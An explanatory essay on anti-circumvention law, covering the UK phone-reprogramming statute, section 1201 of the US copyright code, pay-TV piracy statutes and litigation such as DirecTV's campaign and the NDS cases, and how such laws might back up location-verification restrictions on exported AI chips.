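# Anti-circumvention law as a backstop for hardware restrictions that can be broken

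## Why laws are written to protect locks that can be broken

Anti-circumvention laws punish people who break the technical restrictions built into devices, or who sell others the means to break them. One example is the UK's *Mobile Telephones (Re-programming) Act 2002*, which protects the IMEI, an identifying number in every mobile phone that lets a network refuse service to a stolen handset. Before the Act, police had seen a leaflet offering a £145 kit that would change the number in five seconds, according to Hansard (2002), the record of debates in the UK Parliament. The Act, passed in July 2002, made it an offence to change the number and a separate offence to supply such a kit knowing what the buyer wanted it for.

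A *technical restriction* is a feature of a device's hardware, firmware (the low-level software that runs the hardware) or other software that stops or records a use its maker or a regulator does not allow. *Circumvention* means bypassing or disabling a technical restriction, or feeding it false information, without permission. An example is reprogramming a stolen phone so that it identifies itself to the network as a different handset. A *legal backstop* is a law that punishes circumvention, so that a restriction can have an effect even if it can be broken.

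In 2002 British ministers were pressing manufacturers to make the IMEI harder to change. International standards already required it to resist change, but the handsets then on sale fell short. Meanwhile, phones were involved in 28% of all robberies, up from 8% three years earlier, according to the Home Office's (2002) explanatory notes to the Act. The law also needed a lock to protect, because thieves have no reason to reprogram stolen phones unless networks bar them. Michael Fabricant, an opposition MP who supported the bill, told the Commons that a ban on reprogramming would achieve something only if the networks could disable a handset. Hansard shows that two of them, Vodafone and O2, had only just invested in the technology to do so.

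### Costly to find, cheap to repeat

The first person to break a technical restriction may need months, a laboratory and some luck, but the people who follow need only instructions or a part to plug in. The buyer of the £145 kit, for example, did not have to understand how a handset stores its number.

American satellite television had the same problem in the 1980s. Viewers needed a descrambler, a box containing a chip that the manufacturer switched on once the viewer had paid. The Los Angeles Times (1987) reported that federal marshals had seized descramblers from two electronics firms in Phoenix, which had allegedly fitted them with substitute chips that overrode the security. The firms had advertised in electronics publications that they would modify a customer's box to receive every scrambled channel for a "modest" charge. Designing the first chip of that kind was difficult, but fitting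 one was a routine job for a repair shop.

Fixing a broken lock is expensive by comparison, because the maker has to replace boxes already in people's homes. To cut off the more than 600,000 pirates it counted, the descrambler's manufacturer planned to give about 250,000 new boxes to its paying subscribers and to spend more than $50 million, according to the Los Angeles Times article *New Signal Descrambler Aims to Foil Satellite-Dish ‘Pirates’*.

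Legislators tend to target the trade in circumvention tools and services, because sellers are far fewer than users and have to make themselves known to strangers to sell anything. If the sellers stop, most users cannot break the lock themselves. The usual measure is a *trafficking ban*, which prohibits making, importing, selling or offering tools or services for circumvention, and usually accompanies a ban on the act itself. Section 1201 of the US copyright code, the best-known law of this kind, contains both bans. So does the British phone statute, under which changing the number, possessing the equipment with intent to use it, supplying it and offering to supply it each carry up to five years in prison. Parliament later amended the Act to make offering to do the reprogramming an offence too.

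Bans on tools are awkward because most tools have innocent uses. In the Lords, Lord Campbell-Savours worried that a ban on possessing "anything" usable for reprogramming could catch a person who merely owned a cable, and Norman Baker, an MP, took up the point in the Commons with an amendment to narrow the wording, as Hansard for 24 July 2002 shows. Under the Act, liability depends on the accused's state of mind. A person who has the cable commits an offence only if he intends an unlawful use, and a person who sells it only if he knows or believes that the buyer does. This protects the innocent owner, but prosecutors must also prove that state of mind, which leaves a gap that American parts dealers had already found. The Los Angeles Times' *19 Firms Told Not to Sell Illegal Descramblers* reports that when the Federal Communications Commission, the US broadcasting regulator, warned the firms,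 Howard Walker, who ran a technical services business in Virginia, asked what was wrong with selling parts that the customer could use as he wanted.

### When circumvention pays

Economists who study crime usually treat the decision to break a rule as a comparison of gains and costs. Applied to a technical restriction, circumvention pays when

B > C + pF

where B is the benefit to the person doing it, C is the technical cost of getting past the restriction, p is the chance of punishment and F is the size of the punishment, put into money. The product pF is the *expected penalty*. An engineer who strengthens the lock raises C. A legislator can raise F, and a police force with more investigators can raise p. It makes no difference to the sum which of them does the work, so a mediocre lock with a good law behind it may hold as well as an excellent lock with no law at all.

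An example with invented numbers shows why the seller matters. Suppose a lock takes £20,000 of engineering time to break, and 1,000 owners would each gain £200 from breaking it. No owner will spend £20,000 to gain £200. But if one engineer breaks the lock and sells a kit for £40 that costs £5 to make, C falls from £20,000 to £40 for each owner. A 1% chance of a £2,000 fine adds an expected penalty of £20, bringing the total to £60, so the kit is still well worth buying. To deter owners by punishment alone, prosecutors would have to raise the expected penalty above £160, which at the same fine means convicting more than 80 of the 1,000.

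The seller, by contrast, would earn £35,000 from 1,000 kits after manufacturing costs, and would spend £20,000 on engineering. But he has to advertise, so his chance of conviction might be 50%. With a fine of £50,000, his expected penalty is £25,000, which brings his total cost to £45,000 and makes the business not worth starting. With no kit on the market, each owner again faces the original £20,000 cost, so a believable threat against one person has replaced more than 80 convictions.

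This result is easily overturned. If the seller works in a country where no one will prosecute him, p is zero and he makes a profit again. Members of Parliament saw this problem in 2002. According to Hansard, Baker proposed extending the offence to people who had a phone reprogrammed abroad or through an agent, arguing that the ban would otherwise lose some of its effect. The result also fails if the engineer gives the break away, because the technical cost to each owner then drops to almost nothing and there is no business for prosecution to make unprofitable. Reprogramming software was already available to download when the Lords debated the bill.

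Measured deterrence can also differ a good deal from what the condition implies. People act on the chance of punishment they imagine, which may be far from the real one, and some obey a law regardless of the chance.

A restriction that records a forbidden use without stopping it works almost entirely by raising p. A meter seal or a location report doesn't prevent cheating, but it makes it more likely that someone will notice. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) argue in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that a check on exported chips is worth having if it makes evasion more costly, even when evasion remains possible. But checks of this sort only detect violations, and someone must then investigate and penalize them. In the condition, a higher p adds nothing if F is zero.

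### Individuals, firms and states

Whether circumvention is worthwhile depends heavily on who attempts it. Individuals, firms and states differ in the resources they have for the technical work, the assets a court can reach, how visible they are, and whether they have power over the courts.

Individuals seldom have the skill to find a way to break a lock, so they depend on whoever sells or publishes one. Courts in their own country can reach nearly everything they own, and five years in prison would be disastrous for almost anyone. But they are hard to catch, because they can reprogram a phone at home unseen and police cannot search every house.

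A firm can hire the engineers. It is also much easier to detect, because it advertises, keeps accounts, ships goods through customs and employs people who may talk. A court can seize its inventory and empty its bank account, and its managers can go to prison, so F may be very large. Enforcement is harder when the firm is foreign. US export controls do apply to foreign companies that resell American chips, as Avellar and Grunewald explain, and the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that administers the controls, can decide on its own to impose civil penalties on them. Arrests are harder because they require an indictment and extradition. Tracing chips through a foreign company's records may be impractical unless its government cooperates.

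A state has the most money and patience for the technical work, and can ruin many devices while learning how to open one. It works in buildings that foreign investigators cannot enter without its consent. Most of its property is at home, and much of what it keeps abroad is immune from seizure. Above all, it controls the police and prosecutors, and in many countries the judges as well. Inside its own borders it can therefore set p at zero for its own agencies and any firm working on their behalf. Other governments can still impose sanctions or withhold trade. In that case F represents those measures rather than a fine, and its size depends on what those governments are willing to do and to put up with in return.

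Many cases mix the three. An individual smuggler may use a shell company to supply a government-funded laboratory, and the penalties that frighten him may have no effect on the laboratory.

### Restrictions on AI chips

A *hardware-enabled mechanism* is a technical feature of an AI chip or server that reports on, limits or helps to verify its use. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) includes a design that would let a chip do a set amount of computation, then slow it down or shut it off until the operator obtained a new cryptographic licence. *Location verification* is more modest. It checks that an exported chip is where its export licence says it should be, through inspection, certification by the company holding it, or signals between the chip and a trusted server. Both are under discussion because of export controls.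 The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, but the restriction does little if chips sold to a permitted country are sent onward, which export lawyers call *diversion*. A letter to Nvidia, the leading designer of such chips, published by the Senate Banking Committee, lists recent federal cases alleging $510 million in diverted servers, and exports or attempted exports of $160 million in Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. Bill Foster, a congressman and former physicist, told Reuters that he wanted rules both to track exported chips and to stop unlicensed ones from starting up. Tracking is now the main subject of the Chip Security Act, a bill that congressional leaders had agreed by December 2026 to attach to the annual defence legislation, as Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

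The signal method estimates a chip's location by timing its replies. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a challenge over the internet and measures how long the answer takes. The chip signs its answer with a secret key that no other chip has, which proves its identity. Signals in optical fibre travel roughly 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a 10-millisecond round trip means the chip is no more than about 1,000 kilometres away. Several landmarks together narrow its position to a region. Avellar and Grunewald put the cost at under $1 million for the firmware and between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year for the landmarks. Engineers have already built a rudimentary version for the H100.

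A determined owner can get round the timing check by making a chip's answers arrive faster. Regulators have to allow for the detours that ordinary internet traffic takes, so an owner who rents a private fibre line can make a distant chip look close. Delaying the answers helps less, because a regulator can treat any chip that answers suspiciously slowly as missing. O'Gara and colleagues also describe a more thorough attack, in which the owner reads the secret key out of one chip and loads it into another, which stays at the approved address and answers in its place. Preventing this requires a key that the owner cannot read, and the hardware for that is not finished. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates software-based timing checks as feasible in the near term but lists versions with strong tamper resistance as still needing research. O'Gara and colleagues want protection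 that could hold against well-resourced attackers, possibly including states.

How easily an attack can be repeated matters here as much as it did for phones. Each chip has its own key, so an owner who extracts one key frees only that chip and must repeat the work for the next. But if someone found a flaw in firmware that all the chips share, that one discovery could be used to free thousands.

Without waiting for the bill, Nvidia said on 30 November 2026 that it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialize in renting out AI chips to run its Fleet Intelligence software, as Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. The software, which can show US government inspectors where a processor is, already covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict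 guidelines attached*. Nvidia has not disclosed any penalty for customers that don't comply.

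## How section 1201 of the US copyright code works

Section 1201 protects a technical restriction only if the restriction guards a copyrighted work. Congress passed it in 1998 as part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), partly to carry out two new treaties. Legislators worried that anyone who bought a digital film or program could copy it perfectly and distribute it worldwide. They hoped copyright owners would release more work in digital form if breaking these restrictions was illegal.

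### The bans

Copyright lawyers call a lock of this kind a *technological protection measure* (TPM). An *access control*, such as the password on a music streaming service, is a TPM that keeps people from getting at a work. A *copy control* lets people get at the work but stops them from copying it or doing something else that only the copyright owner may do, such as performing it in public. One lock can be both. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 of Title 17* (2026) gives the example of DVD encryption, which prevents unauthorized viewing as well as copying.

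| | Breaking the control | Making or selling tools to break it |
|---|---|---|
| Access control | Banned by 1201(a)(1) | Banned by 1201(a)(2) |
| Copy control | Not banned | Banned by 1201(b) |

Congress did not ban breaking copy controls because unauthorized copying was already copyright infringement. Getting past a password to read an article was not infringement, so Congress banned it. American law allows some copying without permission, for example in criticism or teaching, as *fair use*. A critic can therefore legally break a copy control to make a fair-use clip, but selling her the software to do it is illegal.

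The U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights* defines circumvention broadly, covering decryption of a work and any other way to "avoid, bypass, remove, deactivate, or impair" a control without the copyright owner's authority. The control must "effectively" restrict access, but this requirement is easy to meet because users need only have to supply some information, or go through some process, that the copyright owner has authorized. In *MDY Industries v. Blizzard Entertainment*, Judge Callahan (2010) held that a control need not be strong or hard to get past. She agreed with an earlier trial judge that a law limited to successful locks would withhold protection exactly where owners needed it.

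A tool is illegal if it meets any one of three tests:

- someone designed or produced it primarily for circumvention;
- it has only limited commercially significant use apart from circumvention;
- the seller knowingly markets it for circumvention.

Under section 1201, unlike the British phone statute, a seller can be liable solely because of the kind of tool sold. A dealer whose part has no real use except breaking locks cannot avoid liability by letting customers decide how to use it. A dealer who sells an ordinary cable is not liable unless he advertises it for breaking locks.

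### Damages and criminal penalties

Section 1203 allows anyone injured by a violation to sue in federal court. A judge can order a seller to stop and impound the devices. The injured party can claim its actual losses and the violator's profits, or choose statutory damages, which require no proof of loss. These run from $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention, or for each device, product, component, offer or service. A court can triple the award against someone who violates section 1201 again within three years of a judgment. It can reduce the award against someone who had no reason to know they were breaking the law.

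Statutory damages grow with each sale, so sellers face much larger awards than users. MDY Industries, the losing firm in Callahan's case, had sold 120,000 licences for a game-playing program and taken in $3.5 million. If a court counted each licence as one product, the minimum award would be $24 million, almost seven times its revenue. A customer who broke one lock once would owe at most $2,500, and only if the copyright owner found him and thought a lawsuit worthwhile.

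Criminal penalties under section 1204 are larger. A first offence carries up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $500,000, and both maximums double for later offences. But prosecutors must prove that the defendant acted wilfully and for commercial advantage or private financial gain. This requirement fits cases against people who sell modchips, the add-on circuits that make a game console accept unapproved software. An engineer who publishes a break for free may face a civil suit but will usually be safe from prosecution. A laboratory that breaks a lock for national security rather than profit will usually be safe from prosecution too, even before it claims any exemption. The criminal provisions do not apply to nonprofit libraries, archives, educational institutions or public broadcasters.

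### Exemptions, including one for the government

Congress wrote several permanent exemptions into the statute, most of them narrow. A library may break an access control to decide whether to acquire a work, but only if it cannot reasonably get an identical copy in another form. A researcher may break encryption to study its weaknesses, but must first make a good-faith effort to get permission. A programmer may reverse engineer a lawfully obtained program to make his own program work with it. The exemptions for encryption research, security testing and reverse engineering also allow people to make or share circumvention tools in some cases.

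Other exemptions come from a rulemaking that the Copyright Office holds every three years. The Office takes evidence from the public, consults the Commerce Department and makes recommendations to the Librarian of Congress. The Librarian decides on exemptions based on whether the ban is interfering, or is likely to interfere in the next three years, with lawful uses of a particular class of works. In 2010, for example, the Librarian allowed people to break the controls on smartphones to install software of their choice.

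The rulemaking can permit people to break an access control but can never permit the sale of tools for doing so, so a person may be allowed to break a lock but have nowhere to legally buy the tools. Only Congress can change that. In 2014, Congress replaced the Librarian's most recent rule on unlocking phones for use with other networks with the 2010 version, and also let owners have someone else unlock their phones for them.

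The government's exemption has few of these limits. Section 1201(e) covers "lawfully authorized investigative, protective, information security, or intelligence activity" by federal, state and local officers, and by anyone working under contract to them. It lifts the bans on trafficking in circumvention tools as well as the ban on circumvention itself, so an intelligence agency can hire a company to build and supply a tool without either of them violating section 1201. The agency doesn't have to ask the Librarian of Congress for an exemption every three years, but it still needs legal authority for the operation, such as a warrant where the law requires one.

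Section 1201 exempts government authorities from its ban on circumvention for good practical reasons. For example, a detective may need to decrypt a suspect's files. The exemption lists only American authorities, so an engineer at a foreign ministry has no defence under it. But a country that copied section 1201 into its own law could also copy the exemption and substitute its own agencies. If China did so, a Chinese military laboratory that broke the restrictions on an American chip would commit no offence under the copied law. This is inferred from the American text and does not describe Chinese law, but any government that writes such a statute has the same reason to exempt itself.

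### Whether circumvention must be tied to infringement

Most modern devices contain software, and copyright protects most software. A manufacturer could therefore put a digital lock on a small program and use section 1201 against rivals who make compatible parts. The Congressional Research Service's *Anticircumvention under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act and Reverse Engineering* describes concern that copyright owners would extend their control in this way to durable goods and the markets for parts. American appeal courts have tried to prevent this in different ways, and they disagree about whether a copyright owner must show that the circumvention leads to infringement.

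*Chamberlain v. Skylink* (2004) concerned garage-door openers. Chamberlain's openers used a rolling code, which changed the signal after each use so that a burglar could not record it and play it back. Skylink sold a universal remote control that bypassed the rolling code by imitating a signal the opener used to resynchronize itself. Chamberlain claimed that the remote gave users unauthorized access to the copyrighted program inside the opener.

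The Federal Circuit, the appeal court that specializes in patents, ruled for Skylink because homeowners who opened their own garage doors were not infringing any copyright. According to *Chamberlain Group v. Skylink Technologies* (2004), on the patent-law blog Patently-O, the judges held that the DMCA created new grounds for liability but no new property right. Kerr, in *Federal Circuit on the DMCA*, quotes their conclusion that the forbidden access must bear "a reasonable relationship" to the protections copyright law otherwise provides. The judges admitted that this test might create some uncertainty.

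The court reasoned that without the link, copyright owners could block fair uses, manufacturers could build monopolies in spare parts, and someone who disabled a burglar alarm might violate copyright law because there were books in the house. The judges also relied on section 1201(c), which preserves existing rights and defences, including fair use. They thought a freestanding right to control access would upset those rights and defences.

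The Sixth Circuit decided *Lexmark v. Static Control* two months later. Lexmark sold discounted toner cartridges on condition that customers returned them after one use. A chip in the cartridge exchanged a coded message with the printer, which would not work if the message was wrong. Static Control made a substitute chip that passed the check and sold it to firms that refilled used cartridges.

*Lexmark International, Inc. v. Static Control Components, Inc.* (Sutton, Merritt and Feikens, 2004) set aside the order that had stopped Static Control's sales. Writing for the majority, Sutton reasoned that the check prevented people from using the printer but did not keep them from the copyrighted program that ran it, because Lexmark had not encrypted the program and anyone who bought a printer could read and copy it. He compared the check to a lock on the back door of a house that has no lock on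 the front. He also distinguished the printer program from the code on a DVD, which displays a copyrighted film when a player runs it. Running Lexmark's program only moved paper and turned motors. Merritt would have gone further and required proof that the defendant's purpose was piracy, because he feared that Lexmark could win next time by writing a more creative program or hiding its code.

*MDY v. Blizzard*, which the Ninth Circuit decided in 2010, involved the computer game *World of Warcraft*. Players advance by completing quests and fighting monsters, and MDY sold a program called Glider that played the early levels for them. Blizzard, the game's publisher, introduced Warden, software that scanned a player's computer for such programs before letting it connect and again during play. MDY then changed Glider to load only after the first scan finished.

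Callahan found that players who used Glider broke a promise to Blizzard but did not infringe its copyright, because they did not copy the game unlawfully or alter it. She nevertheless held MDY liable for trafficking in a tool to break an access control, because she read section 1201(a) as creating a separate right that did not depend on infringement. She pointed out that the ban on tools for breaking copy controls refers to "a right of a copyright owner", whereas the access provisions refer only to a protected "work". Congress had also listed decryption as a kind of circumvention, although decrypting a film to watch it is not necessarily infringement. And it had created a rulemaking to exempt noninfringing uses from the ban, which would be unnecessary if the ban did not cover them.

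The point about the rulemaking is hard to answer. I think Callahan reads the statute's text better, but the Federal Circuit was more realistic about how manufacturers would use it. In response to the worry about monopolies, Callahan said that Congress could amend the statute and that a court could consider antitrust law if a suitable case arose.

*Lexmark* is compatible with much of this. Callahan followed it in holding that Warden did not control access to the game's code, or to individual sounds and pictures, because players already had them on their hard drives. She held that Warden did control access to the live experience of the game, which players could reach only through Blizzard's servers. Her opinion conflicts most sharply with *Chamberlain*.

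### Applying the statute to an AI chip

Suppose a chip's firmware stops the chip after a set amount of computation until the operator obtains a new licence. The firmware also responds to location checks. An engineer sells a patch that disables both features. None of the three appeals involved an AI chip, so applying them to this example is inference.

The most plausible copyrighted work is the firmware. If the chip's owner can read the code from memory, the claim fails under *Lexmark*, because the owner already has access. The chip maker could avoid this by encrypting the code. The engineer would then have to decrypt it to write his patch, and under Callahan's reading that would probably be circumvention even if he infringed no copyright. But the law would be protecting the secrecy of the code rather than the limit on computing. A patch that decrypted the firmware on every customer's chip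 might be an illegal tool, while one that only switched off the limit might not be. Customers want the chip to keep multiplying matrices, and the results are not the chip maker's copyrighted work, just as the movement of paper was not Lexmark's.

A chip maker could strengthen its legal position by keeping some essential software on its own server, as Blizzard did, and sending it only to chips that pass a location check. An operator who faked a location to download the software would be bypassing an access control and copying a program without permission, which might satisfy even the *Chamberlain* test. This works only if the chip needs the software regularly and no one can share a copy.

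Section 1201 otherwise fits location verification poorly. An operator who fools the timing check with a private fibre line doesn't decrypt or read any program. An operator who extracts a chip's secret key and uses it elsewhere has taken a random number, which is unlikely to be a copyrighted work. Two federal trial courts held, in 2004 and 2005, that using someone else's valid password is not circumvention, because the lock then works as designed. A defendant could make the same argument about a genuine key used on the wrong chip.

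The chip maker also cannot easily solve the problem by writing the restriction into the firmware's licence. Blizzard tried something similar when it argued that players who broke its rule against automated play were infringing its copyright. Callahan rejected the argument because the rule had no connection to copying or any other exclusive right. A rule about which country a chip may run in seems no more connected to copyright.

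The right to sue would also probably belong to the chip maker rather than the government, whose export rule has been broken. The chip maker probably owns the firmware's copyright and could sue under section 1203 if it showed an injury. But it has already been paid for a smuggled chip and may not want to sue a customer. It can even make the act lawful by consenting, since circumvention requires the absence of the copyright owner's authority. The government has no copyright in the firmware, and having federal employees write the code would not help, because US law denies copyright to works they produce as part of their jobs. Prosecutors could still bring a criminal case against someone who sold patches for profit, if they first established that the lock protected a copyrighted work. But US copyright law generally does not reach acts committed entirely abroad, where most diverted chips would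 be.

Even a successful civil claim might do little to deter circumvention. Statutory damages are at most $2,500 per device, which is large compared with the price of a game, but an advanced AI chip costs tens of thousands of dollars. An operator who owed the maximum on every chip might treat it as part of the purchase price.

These difficulties arise because section 1201 requires a copyrighted work, which the British phone statute does not. Callahan records that in 1998 the House Commerce Committee proposed moving section 1201 out of the copyright title because the provisions had "little, if anything, to do with copyright law". The proposal failed.

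## Laws against pay-TV piracy and the lawsuits brought under them

American pay-TV statutes avoid the main difficulty with section 1201 because they protect a paid service, whether or not copyright covers its programming. A satellite company scrambles its signal and gives each subscriber an *access card*, a plastic card with a chip that lets their receiver unscramble the channels. European law calls this *conditional access*.

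### What the statutes forbid

Section 553, the U.S. Code's *Unauthorized reception of cable service*, covers cable television. Satellite television comes under section 605, the U.S. Code's *Unauthorized publication or use of communications*, which grew out of a 1934 ban on intercepting radio messages. Both apply to viewers as well as to people who make or distribute equipment for watching without permission. The maximum penalties for a first offence are:

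| Defendant | Cable (section 553) | Satellite (section 605) |
|---|---|---|
| Home viewer | $1,000 and 6 months | $2,000 and 6 months |
| Person who intercepts for profit, such as a bar owner | $50,000 and 2 years | $50,000 and 2 years |
| Commercial maker or seller of equipment | $50,000 and 2 years | $500,000 and 5 years |

Home viewers can therefore go to prison even without the profit motive that section 1201 requires. Section 605 is still more lenient with viewers than with dealers, because it does not count what a person saves by watching pirated channels at home as profit.

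The satellite company can also sue. Under section 605, a viewer owes statutory damages of $1,000 to $10,000 per violation, though a court can award as little as $250 if he had no reason to know he was breaking the law. An equipment dealer owes $10,000 to $100,000, and each device counts as a separate violation. A dealer who sold 1,000 illegal decoders would owe at least $10 million, compared with a minimum of $200,000 under section 1201. Cable companies can recover much less, because section 553 sets one sum of $250 to $10,000 for all the violations in a case, plus up to $50,000 if the defendant acted wilfully and for profit.

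The European Union's *Directive 98/84/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (1998) is aimed at commercial dealing. It required member states to ban the manufacture, import, sale, rental and commercial possession of "illicit devices", meaning equipment or software designed or adapted to open a protected service without the provider's authorization. They also had to ban advertising these devices and commercially installing or maintaining them. The Directive leaves private possession to national law, so a viewer with a pirate card at home might break the law in one member state but not in another. It requires sanctions that are "effective, dissuasive and proportionate", but it does not require criminal penalties or set a scale of fines or prison terms.

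The Directive also adapts more easily to illegal streaming, in which a pirate captures a channel and resends it over the internet, because it covers online services and software as well as broadcasts and boxes. The American statutes depend on how the signal travels. Section 605 should cover a pirate who takes his channels from a satellite, because he has received a satellite signal without permission. His customers receive only an internet stream, so neither statute applies to them as clearly.

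### DirecTV's campaign against buyers

DirecTV, the largest American satellite broadcaster, first pursued dealers and then used their records to find customers. Preston (2006), in *Should Satellite Pirates Walk the Plank?*, describes a 2001 raid on Fulfillment Plus, a California mailing facility that shipped goods for several internet and mail-order sellers. DirecTV obtained hundreds of sales records and credit-card receipts. According to East Bay Express' *There's No Such Thing as Free HBO*, it also raided about half a dozen sellers in the autumn of 2002 and took their customer lists.

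The company then wrote to the people on the lists. In one letter, which Preston reprints, DirecTV gave the recipient two weeks to call an investigator and warned of damages of up to $10,000 per violation, and up to $100,000 for anyone involved in modifying devices. It offered to drop its claims if he handed over the equipment, promised in writing not to pirate again and paid a sum, usually about $3,500. Jason Schultz, a lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, told East Bay Express that DirecTV had picked a figure lower than the cost of hiring a lawyer.

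By the end of June 2003, DirecTV had sent more than 100,000 letters and filed more than 8,700 lawsuits. The totals eventually passed 170,000 letters and 24,000 lawsuits, according to EFF's *Satellite TV Giant Will No Longer Prosecute Users for Mere Possession*.

Schultz conceded that most of the people DirecTV sued had probably pirated its signal at some point. But he said the company had also sued people who did not own a satellite dish, and some of its paying customers. DirecTV could not easily tell pirates from other buyers because a dish receives a signal without sending anything back, so the purchase of equipment was often the only evidence. Much of that equipment also had lawful uses. One engineer who received letters had developed smart cards for medical and security systems, and said he had bought his card programmer for that work.

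After talks with EFF and a Stanford law clinic, DirecTV agreed to stop pursuing people solely for buying general-purpose card readers and programmers. It also promised to investigate every substantive claim of innocence. It continued to investigate people who bought devices that were often designed mainly for piracy.

The campaign was enormous for private litigation, but most pirates still had little to fear from it. The Carmel Group, a consulting firm that Preston cites, estimated that 2.2 million Americans would steal DirecTV's service in 2003. If all 170,000 letters had gone to different pirates and every one of them had paid $3,500, about 8% of pirates would have paid, for an expected penalty of roughly $270 per pirate. The average subscription cost $61 a month, or $732 a year. Even after the expected penalty and $249 for equipment, the price one defendant paid, a pirate would come out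 ahead within a year. The real odds of paying were lower than 8%, since some people got more than one letter and some recipients were innocent.

These odds varied widely, though. Buyers were almost certain to get a letter if DirecTV had obtained their dealer's records, but people who had borrowed equipment from a friend almost certainly would not get one. Buyers could not know in advance which dealers DirecTV would raid, so the letters may have frightened people more than the average suggests.

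### What the courts said about possession

DirecTV wanted to sue buyers of piracy devices without proving that they had watched anything. It relied on the Wiretap Act, which makes it a crime to possess a device while knowing, or having reason to know, that its design makes it useful mainly for secretly intercepting communications. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. A different section allows the victim of an interception to sue. DirecTV argued that because pirates had intercepted its signal, it could sue anyone who had violated any part of the Act.

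Judge Pryor (2004), in *DIRECTV, Inc. v. Treworgy*, rejected this argument for the Eleventh Circuit. The Fulfillment Plus records listed Mike Treworgy as the buyer of two devices. The Act lets a victim sue the person who "engaged in that violation", and Pryor read "that violation" as the interception, disclosure or use of a communication. Possession was a separate crime for prosecutors to pursue. He also doubted that the Constitution would let a federal court hear such a claim, because possession alone had caused DirecTV no more than hypothetical harm. DirecTV said that private lawsuits would help enforce the law, but Pryor replied that only Congress could create a right to bring them.

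In Florida alone, DirecTV had about 1,800 pending complaints alleging violations of the possession section. Trial courts around the country had split almost evenly on the question, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Private Rights of Action and the Wiretap Act* (2004). Pryor's ruling bound only the trial courts in Alabama, Florida and Georgia.

A year later the Fifth Circuit made it harder to use a purchase as proof of piracy. Marc Robson, a computer consultant, had bought a $249 device that DirecTV said had no significant use except piracy. DirecTV also accused him of asking on a piracy website for help assembling another device, which he denied. It had no evidence that he owned the dish, receiver and access card he would have needed. In *DIRECTV, Inc. v. Robson*, Judge Higginbotham (2005) admitted that the urge to infer use from purchase was powerful, but wrote that allowing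 the claim would in effect create a civil action for possession that Congress had not provided.

Higginbotham did revive a section 605 claim that Robson had illegally assembled a device. The claim mattered because the minimum damages for a device violation are ten times those for unauthorized viewing. According to EFF's *Court Blocks DirecTV's Heavy-Handed Legal Tactics*, the Ninth Circuit later took a narrower view, holding that the ban on assembling and modifying equipment does not reach people who merely use or tinker with it. Viewers could still be liable if DirecTV could show they had pirated its signal. In *DIRECTV, Inc. v. Bennett* (2006), the Fifth Circuit allowed a Wiretap Act claim against one such viewer to go ahead.

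### The claims against NDS

Two broadcasters accused a firm, NDS, of circumvention, rather than viewers or small dealers. NDS supplied access-card technology to pay-TV companies and belonged mainly to News Corporation, Rupert Murdoch's media group. Canal+, a French broadcaster that made a rival card, sued NDS in California in 2002. It claimed that NDS had extracted the code from the Canal+ card in a laboratory in Haifa, Israel, and arranged for the code to appear on the internet, where counterfeiters found it. Canal+ put its losses at more than $1 billion. NDS called the charges "outrageous and baseless", according to Next TV's *Canal Plus*.

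Much of the alleged damage was in Italy. Canal+ controlled Telepiu, a satellite service there with 1.8 million subscribers, and News Corporation owned half of its smaller competitor, Stream. CNN Money's *Satellite Espionage?* (2003) reports that cheap counterfeit Telepiu cards flooded the country in late 1999, and that Telepiu's pretax losses rose from $187 million that year to $255 million in 2000. Federal prosecutors in San Diego subpoenaed NDS's records.

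No court decided whether Canal+'s allegations against NDS were true. Canal+'s parent company, Vivendi Universal, was in financial trouble and in April 2003 sold Telepiu, the business allegedly harmed, to Telecom Italia and NDS's parent company, News Corporation. TVTechnology's *Canal+ litigation against NDS terminated* reports that the sale ended all litigation between the parties, and Canal+ agreed to a dismissal that barred it from suing again on the same claims.

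EchoStar, the American satellite company now called Dish Network, made similar accusations in a 2003 lawsuit that went to trial in 2008. It said that NDS had reverse-engineered its cards and leaked the results, forcing EchoStar to replace more than 9 million cards. Trial testimony confirmed that NDS engineers in Haifa had reverse-engineered satellite-TV cards, according to Next TV's *EchoStar Wins Piracy Case*. It was harder to show that NDS caused the wave of piracy. NDS's lawyers pointed out that people had been describing weaknesses in EchoStar's system online as early as 1998, according to Next TV's *Jury Mulls Value of Satellite Pirates’ Booty*.

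The jury found for EchoStar on the claims under section 605 and two California provisions, and for NDS on the claims under section 1201 and a federal racketeering law. The final judgment in *EchoStar Satellite Corp. v. NDS Group PLC* (U.S. District Court for the Central District of California) gave EchoStar $1,500 in statutory damages, about $420 in other payments, and an injunction against further interception. NDS maintained that the damages related to a single incident involving a test card, according to Advanced Television's *NDS v Nagrastar, nominal damages* (2008).

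EchoStar then lost far more in legal fees. The trial judge had ordered each side to pay part of the other's fees, but in 2010 an appeal court decided that EchoStar, which had sought up to $2 billion, had won nothing significant and owed NDS about $17.9 million. Next TV's *EchoStar Pays NDS $18.9M To Resolve Hacking Litigation* reports that EchoStar paid $18.9 million, including costs and interest, in March 2012.

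NDS always denied its rivals' allegations, and the two cases don't show that they were true. The cases do illustrate how hard it is to hold a capable firm responsible once a break is public, because the code looks the same whoever posted it and a rival has lawful reasons to study other companies' cards. Enforcement also depended on the victim's finances and business plans, and Canal+ lost its reason to sue when its parent needed to sell.

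### Lawsuits or new cards

DirecTV began suing buyers partly because suing dealers had not worked well enough. "Sure, we shut them down, and another one pops up," its spokesman, Robert Mercer, told East Bay Express. By 2003 pirates were publishing new codes online whenever the satellite companies changed their encryption, according to Preston, so a new dealer needed little more than stock and a website.

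Technical fixes did not last either. Satellite companies periodically sent signals that disabled pirate cards, and dealers responded by selling equipment to restore them. Techdirt's *Suit Accuses DirecTV Of Bombarding Users With Piracy Threats* (2002), a blog post, describes one such attack about two years earlier. DirecTV expected it to make piracy nearly impossible, but pirates found ways around it. Replacing every card is more thorough but expensive, as the makers of the 1980s descrambler had found with far fewer boxes.

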